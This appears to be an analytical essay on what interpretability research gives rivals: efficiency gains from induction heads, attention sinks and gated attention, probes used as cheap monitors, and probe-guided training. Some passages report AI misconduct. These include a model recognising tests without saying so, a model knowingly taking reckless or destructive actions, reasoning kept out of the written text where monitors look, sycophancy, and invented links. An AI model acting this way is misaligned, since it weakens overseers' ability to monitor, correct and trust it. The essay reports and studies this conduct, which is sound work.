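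The researchers compare this set of words to a global workspace, an idea from theories of the mind in which a small amount of information is available to many mental processes at once. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, finds compelling evidence in the paper that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. The reviewer expects the lens to have useful but limited applications, such as suggesting explanations for unusual behaviour. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version of the lens finds intermediate results more reliably.

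A competitor learns mainly about language models in general from this work. It can apply the published method to its own models and look for the same kind of working memory. The study also shows which concepts Sonnet 4.5 was using on particular prompts, some of which might not appear in its output. But it would help a competitor judge the model's ability to know how many steps the model can take without writing them out and how often it gets them right, and a few examples don't show either.

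Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The card appears to classify this under "evasive abilities", judging by the section headings listed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The ability belongs there because developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, which is less useful if the important steps happen elsewhere. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

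Outsiders could probably check the Mythos result. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable is available to all users. A competitor could give Fable hard problems, ask for immediate answers, and count how many were correct. It could do the same with older Claude models if the service let it stop them from reasoning in writing first. The system card saves competitors this work and shows that the test is worth running. It reveals much less than a circuit study of how the model solves the problems would.

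Studies of a model's inner workings may also be more valuable to competitors when the model doesn't write out all its reasoning. Some of the laboratories that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude tried to obtain its written reasoning. If newer models do more of their reasoning internally, distillers will have fewer written steps to copy, and a published study may be the only way to see some of the unwritten ones.

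### Knowing that an ability exists

Evidence that a rival's model can do something may persuade a developer to pursue the same ability, because it reduces the risk of spending money on something impossible. But the findings about Haiku's rhymes and arithmetic do not include the training data, the training method or enough detail for another laboratory to reproduce those abilities.

Anthropic probably had no method for producing these particular abilities that it could have kept secret. Its engineers trained Haiku to predict text, and its researchers later discovered the rhyming circuit and the parallel routes for addition, which nobody had designed. A rival that trains a similar model on similar text may get similar circuits without trying. The existence of these abilities was also only partly new, since Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence of both multi-step reasoning and planning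 in language models.

The Mythos 5.2 result is a more interesting signal because it describes a large improvement in a current model, but it doesn't identify the cause. The model might have more layers, which would allow more steps per token, or it might have better training data, or its training might have rewarded shorter reasoning. A competitor would have to test these possibilities itself. A detailed circuit study could narrow them down. For example, if the study showed that the model failed whenever it ran out of layers, a competitor would have a reason to build a deeper model.

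Some findings about faults are closer to instructions, but only for avoiding the fault. For example, badly translated training examples caused Opus 4.6 to switch languages.

### How recent the findings are

A signal is worth less to a competitor if it concerns an old model. Anthropic's detailed studies have often appeared months after the models they describe, but its system cards contain internal findings about models that are new:

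| Finding | Model introduced | Finding published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| Working memory in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | July 2026 | 9 months |
| Unspoken test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026 | None |
| Unwritten problem-solving in Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | November 2026 | None |

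The older circuit work also focused on smaller models, first the research model that Ameisen and colleagues used and then Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model. A competitor reading about Haiku in March 2025 therefore did not learn about Anthropic's newest training methods or its most capable product.

By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's most capable model at the time. According to a passage quoted by jc-aiwiki, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic withheld the model from general release, so most competitors couldn't test or distil it. Nearly everything in the card was therefore information they couldn't have obtained themselves, including ordinary benchmark scores.

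Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. A customer who saw such an action couldn't tell from it whether the model had misunderstood its instructions or had recognised that it was doing something it shouldn't. The finding helps customers decide how closely to supervise the model. It may embarrass Anthropic, but it would do little to help a competitor build a more capable model.

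Developers will probably publish more findings about new models. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and that the need to investigate misbehaviour and explain its causes publicly is growing. This will shorten the delay that used to make internal findings less useful to competitors, so their usefulness will depend more on how much detail is published. A developer can report in a system card that a new model recognises tests or reasons without writing its reasoning out, while withholding the tools, full transcripts and circuit graphs that might help a competitor work out why.

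## Have interpretability findings made models cheaper to build or run?

An interpretability paper that showed how to train a model with less computing power or run it with less memory would help a rival much more than learning how Claude plans a rhyme, which is of little use to a rival. The paper wouldn't have to mention any closed model.

How much publishing interpretability findings helps rivals make cheaper models depends on how the findings contribute to improvements. Sometimes researchers work out why a model behaves as it does and use that explanation to improve it. Sometimes a finding only suggests a design or a way to test one. And sometimes engineers find an improvement by trying many variants, and the explanation comes later. If explanations mostly come later, a laboratory that kept its interpretability research secret would do very little to stop rivals from making their models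 more efficient.

### Induction heads

Language models predict text better as they read more of it, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced much of this ability to a simple circuit. They measured the ability by comparing a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text with its average loss on the 50th.

The circuit consists of attention heads. Each head compares a list of numbers from the current token (the query) with a list from each earlier token (its key). The better the match, the more the head copies from another list from that token (its value).

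Suppose a text contains the invented surname "Velkan", which the tokenizer splits into "Vel" and "kan", and later reaches "Vel" again. Two heads in different layers work together to complete the name:

1. At the first "kan", a head in an early layer copies in information about the previous token. The activation for "kan" now includes a record that "Vel" came before it.
2. At the second "Vel", a head in a later layer looks for earlier tokens with such a record of "Vel", and finds "kan".
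3. The later head, called the induction head, copies "kan" forward and raises its score as the next token.

The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it does not rely on a memorised list of common phrases. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improves. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, switching off the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they had only correlational evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning.

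*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more recent causal test on an artificial prediction task. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than with them but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

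### From induction heads to new architectures

Attention is expensive because each token looks back at every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size:

$$x_i = A\,x_{i-1} + B\,u_i, \qquad y_i = C\,x_i + D\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at token $i$, $x_i$ is the summary and $y_i$ is the output. The computation per token stays constant however long the text is. But in 2022 such models were still clearly worse at language than attention-based models.

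To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) tested existing state space models on two artificial tasks that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In the induction task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and must answer "2". The models did poorly on both. The researchers concluded that the models struggled to remember particular tokens and to compare tokens across a sequence, and designed a layer called H3 to do both. One part of H3 shifts recent inputs along a short memory, turning [a, b, c] into [0, a, b], and another multiplies stored information by the current input to test for a match.

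They tested the layers in two-layer models on the artificial tasks and in 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters on web text. Perplexity measures prediction error, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Layer type | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |
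| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |

H3 closed about 90% of the gap between S4D and attention. Larger hybrids of H3 and attention generated text 2.4 times as fast as standard models. The speed came from the running summary and better code for graphics chips. The work on induction helped make the faster design accurate enough to be useful.

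The same table gives reasons for doubt. S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both artificial tasks but was worse on real text, so the tasks are an imperfect guide to quality. H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces also shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2 once each model had two attention layers. An engineer could therefore have got most of the benefit by adding two attention layers to an existing design, without knowing about induction heads.

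In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used harder versions of the same tasks to identify which properties of attention a replacement that used less compute had to keep. One is that the way a layer combines tokens depends on the tokens themselves. Their design matched a standard model of 335 million parameters with 20 per cent less training compute. It was twice as fast as well-optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on texts of 64,000.

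In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) started from the induction task and a copying task in which the model must keep some tokens and ignore others. Earlier state space models apply the same fixed matrices to every token, so they can't keep or ignore a token based on its content. Mamba computes some of those matrices from the current input. It generated text five times as fast as standard models of similar size, and the 3-billion-parameter version matched standard models twice its size. It did not reproduce attention's mechanism exactly. According to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), Mamba needs longer contexts than attention-based models before induction emerges.

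In all three projects, interpretability research gave the designers a test and a reason to think it mattered, but not the designs themselves. Some of the tests were older than that research. *Zoology* (2023), which calls this way of working "mechanistic design", notes that researchers were already testing neural networks on associative recall in 2014, eight years before the paper on induction heads. The designers would probably have had a similar test anyway, but less reason to rely on it. This is still a clear case of a capability externality. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic presented their research as a contribution to safety, and within a year academics elsewhere were using it to build faster models.

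### Attention sinks

While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory in a long conversation, but models that did this suddenly produced nonsense.

In MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Guangxuan Xiao describes running into the problem during an internship at Meta in the summer of 2023. The model began to fail as soon as the first tokens left the cache, although those tokens often carried little meaning. When Xiao plotted the model's attention, he found that most layers directed a large share of it to those first tokens.

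Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, explain this by the formula that turns a head's match scores $s_i$ into shares of attention:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A head's attention shares always add up to 1, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. During training, models learn to put the unneeded attention on the first tokens, which every later token can attend to. The researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

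Suppose an attention head gives the first token a score of 5 and four other tokens a score of 0. The first token gets 97.4 per cent of the attention, and the others get about 0.66 per cent each. If the first token leaves the cache, the other four get 25 per cent each. The head now copies 38 times as much from each of them, although none of them is relevant.

The remedy is to keep the first four tokens in the cache permanently, along with the most recent ones. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, and 5.40 with the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content. This method let existing models process 4 million tokens without retraining.

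The method was up to 22.2 times as fast as the main alternative, which recomputes the whole window for every new token, but the model still cannot use text it has discarded. Still, this is the strongest case here of a finding that caused an improvement, because an engineering problem prompted the analysis and the solution came directly from it. Someone could have found the same method by trying different ways to shorten the cache, but the analysis also provided an explanation of why it worked and a possible way to build it into new models.

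### Learned sinks and gated attention

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a design in two open-weight models. Each attention head has a learned number $b$ that adds a term to the denominator:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If $b$ is 5 in the earlier example, the four irrelevant tokens get 0.66 per cent each even without the first token, and the rest of the attention is not assigned to any token. The Chinese model MiMo-V2-Flash has the same feature, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

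MIT HAN Lab says OpenAI's card attributes the design to Xiao's work, but OpenAI describes the mechanism there only as "similar to" attention sinks and to an earlier proposal for changing the denominator. OpenAI also doesn't report in the card how much the change improved the models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the gpt-oss models still rely on the first token for some purposes, because the learned number absorbs attention but can't contribute information. The finding seems to have influenced the design, but its value in money or computing power is unknown.

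The measurements for gated attention are much better. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants of models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The best variant multiplies each number in a head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. A gate near zero switches off that part of the output, so the head has less need for a sink.

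In the larger model, this gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Using extra parameters for more heads or experts instead lowered it to 5.953 at best. The gate also cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and added less than 2 per cent to running time. The gain was smaller in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130 with the total size held constant.

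The team found the best position for the gate by comparing alternatives, then investigated why it worked. They gave two reasons. The gate adds a non-linear step between two matrices that would otherwise act as one, and it switches off irrelevant output. To test the second reason, they restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1 so that the gates could no longer switch anything off. Perplexity rose to 5.900, and the first token got 45.1 per cent of the attention again.

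Removing the sinks was probably not the main reason for the improvement, though. A version in which all the heads shared the same gates still sent 30.1 per cent of attention to the first token, yet achieved about 85 per cent of the reduction in perplexity. Sinks may matter more when engineers extend a model beyond the length it was trained on. On a long-text benchmark, the gated and ungated models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, before extension, but at 128,000 tokens the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated one 31.65.

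In a talk, Xiangming Gu says the designs of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss took attention sinks into account. According to the published record, the team developed gated attention mostly by trial and error, and a later explanation helped them understand which features of the gate were essential.

### Smaller memories and smaller models

Attention heads differ in how far back they attend. An induction head may have to retrieve a name from 50,000 tokens ago, while other heads use only recent words and an attention sink. An engineer who could tell them apart could store the full text only for the long-range heads. If a quarter of the heads needed all of a 131,072-token text and the others needed only 1,024 tokens each, the cache would shrink to about 26 per cent of its full size. But if the engineer misclassified a long-range head, the model could lose access to some early detail.

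A simpler method already achieves much of this. In gpt-oss-120b, every other layer attends to only the last 128 tokens. Based on the dimensions in OpenAI's model card, this cuts the cache for a text of maximum length from 4.8 billion numbers to 2.4 billion. OpenAI says it took the alternating pattern from GPT-3, and using it doesn't require identifying any circuits. Interpretability would help here only if it improved on this fixed pattern.

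A circuit can also help identify which components to remove. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) tested this on a task in which a model reads about objects in boxes and must say what one box contains. They identified a circuit in Llama 3 3B with about 11 per cent of its attention heads, and replaced the output of all the other heads with their average. Accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.70. When they kept the same number of randomly chosen heads instead, accuracy was close to zero.

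Nine in ten heads seem removable with little loss on the one narrow task tested. The heads outside the circuit presumably matter for other tasks that a general-purpose model needs to do. Removing them would also shrink many models only modestly, because attention accounts for a small part of their parameters. In gpt-oss-120b, it accounts for less than 1 per cent.

The main purpose of the study was to make distillation work better. Besides training the student on the teacher's outputs, Wadhwa and colleagues trained parts of it to work like the teacher's circuit. They matched heads in the two models by how much accuracy changed without each one, then minimised this loss:

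$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{c} \left(1 - \text{CKA}_c\right)$$

The first term is the usual distillation loss. For a pair of matched heads, $c$, CKA measures whether both heads represent the same prompts as similar to each other. It is 1 when the two heads agree completely, and it works even if they have different sizes.

The teacher was Llama 3 8B. Besides the boxes task, the researchers used short stories in which a model has to work out what a character believes:

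| Model and training | Boxes task | Beliefs task |
|---|---|---|
| 8B teacher | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 3B, before distillation | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 3B, standard distillation | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 3B, also matching whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3B, also matching circuit heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 3B, also matching random heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 1B, standard distillation | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1B, also matching circuit heads | 0.77 | 0.64 |

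On the boxes task, the 3B student lost three points relative to its teacher instead of seven. The 1B student that matched circuit heads did about as well as a 3B student with standard distillation, so matching the circuit allowed a roughly threefold reduction in size on these two tasks. Random matches made the student worse than it was before distillation, which suggests that matching the correct circuit mattered.

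Here the finding does cause an improvement, but a narrow one. The method works only if someone already knows the circuit and the student model already has some of the ability. It also needs the teacher's weights, which rules out closed models. The researchers recommend standard distillation for anyone who wants a generally capable small model.

### Probes as cheap monitors

Developers of commercial models have reported large savings from probes. Many of these developers screen conversations for dangerous requests, such as help with cyberattacks. Screening with a second language model can double the cost of the service if that model is as large as the first. A probe uses activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds only a small calculation.

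For a linear probe that reads every layer, the number of operations per token is about twice the number of layers times the hidden dimension. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, that is:

$$2 \times 62 \times 5{,}376 \approx 670{,}000$$

The probe needs almost no computation. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, 12,000 times as many as the probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger ratio from the same calculation with smaller dimensions for this model.

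Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes with language models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their error score gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic:

| Monitor | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% |
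| Simple linear probe | 6.18% |

The selected probe was slightly less accurate than Flash but more than 10,000 times cheaper. The best arrangement combined the two, using Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

Anthropic's system also starts with a probe, which passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system needs about one-fortieth of the computing used by a single classifier that reads everything. Probes account for only part of that reduction. Before adding them, the team had already cut computing by a factor of 5.4 with newer models, better engineering and a small language model that screened traffic for a larger one.

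The remaining factor of eight is easy to account for. The small screening model made up 77 per cent of the cost of the earlier arrangement, and a nearly free probe replaced it. The share of traffic that went on to the larger classifier also fell, from about 10 to 5.5 per cent. On a scale where an older system costs 100, the arrangement without probes cost 27.8, so the expected new cost is:

$$27.8 \times 0.23 \times \frac{5.5}{10} \approx 3.5$$

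*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's original system added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. If the older system in this comparison added the same amount, the new one adds less than 1 per cent.

Probes save money only for developers that would otherwise pay for a more expensive monitor. They don't make the main model any cheaper to train or run. The saving does depend directly on interpretability research, because probes began as a tool for studying what a model's layers represent. But trial and error helped here too. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds, and an automated search by Google's AlphaEvolve system found a design with an error of 2.53 per cent, slightly better than the one they selected. (Developers can also use probes to provide rewards during training, which has different risks.)

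### Understanding or trial and error?

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues that analysis has driven many of the field's improvements and that interpretability researchers get too little credit. Potts's examples include H3, attention sinks, and a 2013 image classifier whose designers improved it by examining what it had learned. He also cites the encodings that mark each token's position in a text. Researchers studied why early versions failed on long texts and developed better ones, which helped make today's long context windows possible.

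The opposing view is that nearly all progress has come from larger models and from engineers who try many changes and keep the ones that work. Gated attention fits this view well. H3 fits it partly, because adding a couple of ordinary attention layers nearly eliminated its advantage over a design that failed the induction task.

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis, such as plotting attention to find out why a model fails. He is clearly right on that definition, because good engineers do this all the time. But that definition also makes his claim less relevant to decisions about publication, since a laboratory could hardly stop its engineers or its rivals from diagnosing faults. If interpretability means finding features and circuits, it has led to far fewer savings. None of the savings described here came from a sparse autoencoder,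 a transcoder or an attribution graph of a closed model.

Understanding how models work could become more valuable as experiments become more expensive. Each 15-billion-parameter model in Qiu and colleagues' main comparison took about 6 × 10²¹ operations to train, assuming the usual six operations per token for each of the 2.5 billion active parameters. Few laboratories could afford 30 such comparisons on a frontier model, so a theory that ruled out most of the variants in advance would save a great deal. But engineers can test ideas on small models first, and systems like AlphaEvolve can run many of the experiments for them. It isn't clear which effect will be stronger. The evidence so far suggests that most efficiency gains have come from trial and error, though analysis has produced a few important ones.

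### What a rival can take from a paper

Some of these savings transfer almost immediately. Xiao and colleagues published their paper on attention sinks in September 2023. Intel added the method to its software in October, Hugging Face in December, and Nvidia in January 2024. Other methods need more than a paper:

| Method | What the paper provides | What a rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the first four tokens | The complete method | Only its existing model |
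| Learned sinks and gated attention | The equations, and for gates a comparison of variants | A new training run |
| H3, Hyena and Mamba | The designs and the tests behind them | A new training run and fast code, which is public for H3 and Mamba |
| Circuit distillation | The loss and a way to match heads | The teacher's weights and a known circuit |
| Probes as monitors | Probe designs and training methods | Its own activations and labelled examples |

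The trained probes would be almost useless to a rival, because they fit only the activations of the model they came from. The labelled examples are harder to replace. Google's cybersecurity experts labelled many of the requests in its dataset, and a rival would have to pay for similar work. With gated attention, by contrast, a reader can train just the winning variant without paying for the expensive search that found it.

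Method papers reveal the least about a developer's own model, but they describe nearly all the savings a rival could use. A developer that publishes its methods and withholds its dictionaries therefore keeps its model's secrets but still shares any efficiency gains the methods describe.

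## Can interpretability be used to train better models?

Developers can use probes and other interpretability tools to change what a model learns, as well as to monitor a finished model. If training this way works, publishing the methods could help a rival build a better model, not just a cheaper one.

Most of this work concerns post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. One common form is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring is quick in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result, but a long answer about legal history may contain dozens of claims that someone has to look up.

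### Features as Rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to score such answers. The researchers, who work at Goodfire, wanted to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that models present as fact. They thought a model's activations might show doubt about a claim even when its text doesn't, and that a probe could detect this doubt. They used Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.

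For labelled examples, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and look them up on the web. They trained probes to imitate Gemini's judgements, and then used the probes in four steps:

1. One probe finds the words that make a checkable claim, and another estimates how likely the claim is to be false.
2. If a claim looks doubtful, a separate prompt asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. Gemma picks one and writes a short passage to go with it.
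3. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the passage. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, whose weights stay the same throughout training.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the Gemma in training so that it writes more high-scoring passages.

The researchers multiplied each probe score by legibility and relevance ratings that the original Gemma gave in text, so a garbled passage would earn little even if the probe scored it highly.

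The probes are also part of the final system. For each doubtful claim, it generates 32 candidate passages, takes a majority vote on whether to retract or correct, and keeps the highest-scoring candidate of the winning type. It inserts that passage into the answer, and Gemma continues writing from there. This reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent compared with the original model. If the original made 100 false claims, the reduction would break down like this:

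| Reason for the reduction | Fewer false claims | Needs the probes at run time |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 | No |
| Inserted passages make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 | Yes |
| The passages fix or withdraw the claims they address | 13 | Yes |

So 48 of the 58 points depend on running the monitor alongside the model. When the researchers kept the inserted passages out of the answers, the reduction was 31 per cent. The original Gemma achieved about the same reduction with the monitor and inserted passages but no reinforcement learning. Anyone who attaches good probes to an existing model can therefore get about half of the headline result.

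The monitor also missed many errors, catching 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations. Gemma corrected 22 per cent of the caught hallucinations and properly retracted another 36 per cent, which together make up about a third of all the hallucinations.

The strongest result is how much less the probes cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. The probes cost about $3,818, roughly 90 times less per passage. These figures cover only scoring, not the one-off set of labels from Gemini that the probes also needed.

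Gemma made fewer errors after training even though it said about as much as before. Without inserted passages, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about two points of the original's. Gemini graded both the training examples and the final results, so the same mistakes could have affected both, although the researchers checked many labels by hand.

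They also prompted the original Gemma to rate its own passages from 1 to 10. When choosing among 256 candidates, the system succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often with the probes than with these ratings. This supports the idea behind the method, since Gemma's activations contained information about its passages that was missing from its ratings.

### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire has a broader plan it calls "intentional design". *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, explains the plan with the example of a model trained on arithmetic solutions written in pirate speech. The model gets better at arithmetic, but it also starts talking like a pirate, which the developer doesn't want.

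Training changes a model's weights by following the gradient, which shows how small changes would affect the loss. To see what an example would teach, Goodfire compares the gradient with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In symbols, the score for feature $j$ is:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{j,t}\,(w_j \cdot g_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $f_{j,t}$ is the feature's strength at token $t$, $w_j$ is its direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient in the residual stream at that token. A score far from zero suggests the example would change the model's use of that feature. In the pirate example, features for arithmetic and pirate speech stood out, but so did irrelevant ones, such as those for encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So". A person, or a language model following written instructions, could use such a list to decide which changes to keep.

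Deleting the direction for pirate speech from a model's update does not stop the model from learning it. Suppose the update at one layer is (3, 4), where the first number concerns arithmetic and the second pirate speech. The deletion leaves (3, 0), but the training text is still in pirate speech, so the model can still reduce its loss by producing it. Many parts of a model can support pirate speech, and training will strengthen the ones that the deletion missed or create a new representation of it.

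McGrath instead proposes changing what the model has to learn from the data. One published method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that accounts for the unwanted behavior. If the training responses contain pirate speech, for example, the developer adds "talk like a pirate" to the prompts, which makes the model less likely to adopt pirate speech as a general habit. The developer removes the instruction after training. Goodfire says it also has algorithms that select directly from the list of features, but the essay does not describe them.

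Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, show why several of these methods are related. With the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, the best possible result of reinforcement learning is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 1 per cent of the starting model's answers are in pirate speech, and the scoring accidentally gives those answers one extra point. Training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and $\beta$ sets the size of that penalty. With $\beta$ = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a pirate answer by $e^{1/\beta} = e^4$, or about 55, which raises the share of pirate answers to 36 per cent. A developer with a probe for pirate speech can subtract the extra point, which keeps the share at 1 per cent. Inoculation prompting instead makes pirate answers likely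 throughout training, so the model has little left to learn. Filtering removes the training examples that reward pirate answers.

The researchers tested these methods by planting unwanted habits in a model's training data. The model trained on this data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of unrelated test questions, and all four methods reduced this substantially. Faults that hadn't been planted were harder to fix. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the work, reports that ordinary training on a public dataset made a model invent web links and flatter users who proposed nonsensical physics. The new methods made both habits less common, but not as rare as they were before the training.

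### Persona vectors and the choice of training data

A developer can also look for harmful examples before training. Much of this work builds on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure starts from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and collects activations from responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups.

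Subtracting the vector from a model's activations suppresses the trait. Adding it during fine-tuning can also keep the model from acquiring the trait. The added vector already shifts the activations in the direction that training on the data would push them, so the weights change less. The developer removes the vector after training, much like an inoculation prompt.

To screen training data, Chen and colleagues compare each training answer, $y$, with the answer the model would have given itself, $y'$. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score as:

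$$I = v \cdot \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector and $a$ is the activation for prompt $x$ with each answer. Suppose a training answer scores 7 for sycophancy and the model's own answer scores 6.5. The difference is only 0.5, so training on the example probably won't make the model much more sycophantic. A milder training answer that scores 4 is more of a concern if the model's own answer scores 1, because the difference is 3.

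Kowal and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that scores only the training answer. They used it to rank a public set of conversations by how likely each was to make a model "evil", and then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on different amounts of the data:

| Training data | Instruction-following score | "Evil" score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0.5 |
| All conversations | 67 | 2.3 |
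| Safest 5 per cent | 67 | 0.8 |

The smaller set gave the same instruction-following score with much less of the unwanted behaviour. The version that needs less compute ran 20 times faster than a standard gradient-based method. In other tests, it sometimes failed when the training data seemed unrelated to the trait, such as when training on mathematical mistakes made a model "evil".

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applies a similar method to a fault that nobody had planted. During preference training, OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, became more willing to fulfil harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Each example in this kind of training pairs a better response with a worse one. The researchers built a probe from the model's activations for complying and refusing responses, and used it to rank the 378,000 training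 examples. Retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked examples cut the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on those examples instead cut it by 78 per cent, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe and $500 with a language model as judge.

Bhalla and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to predict how training on about 260,000 preference examples would change a model. Across the whole dataset, the predicted changes in the model's features matched the actual changes with an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. For particular kinds of prompt, the figure fell to 0.58. They also found problems that developers would be unlikely to test for, including a group of examples that taught the model to write fan fiction about flatulence that kills fish.

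Removing the training examples linked to a habit doesn't always remove the habit. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and tried to remove habits such as bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with probes, other activation-based methods, gradients and a language model, then removed the top 10 or 25 per cent. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10 per cent did not make the model say it less often.

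The exception was refusal, which is also the behaviour Goodfire changed in OLMo 2, so the two results are compatible. Rosser and Lee suspect that the earlier stages of training had already taught most of the other habits as part of an assistant's general manner, so almost any fine-tuning data for an assistant, even coding problems alone, could make the model show them. Their experiments used shortened fine-tuning, so full training might give different results.

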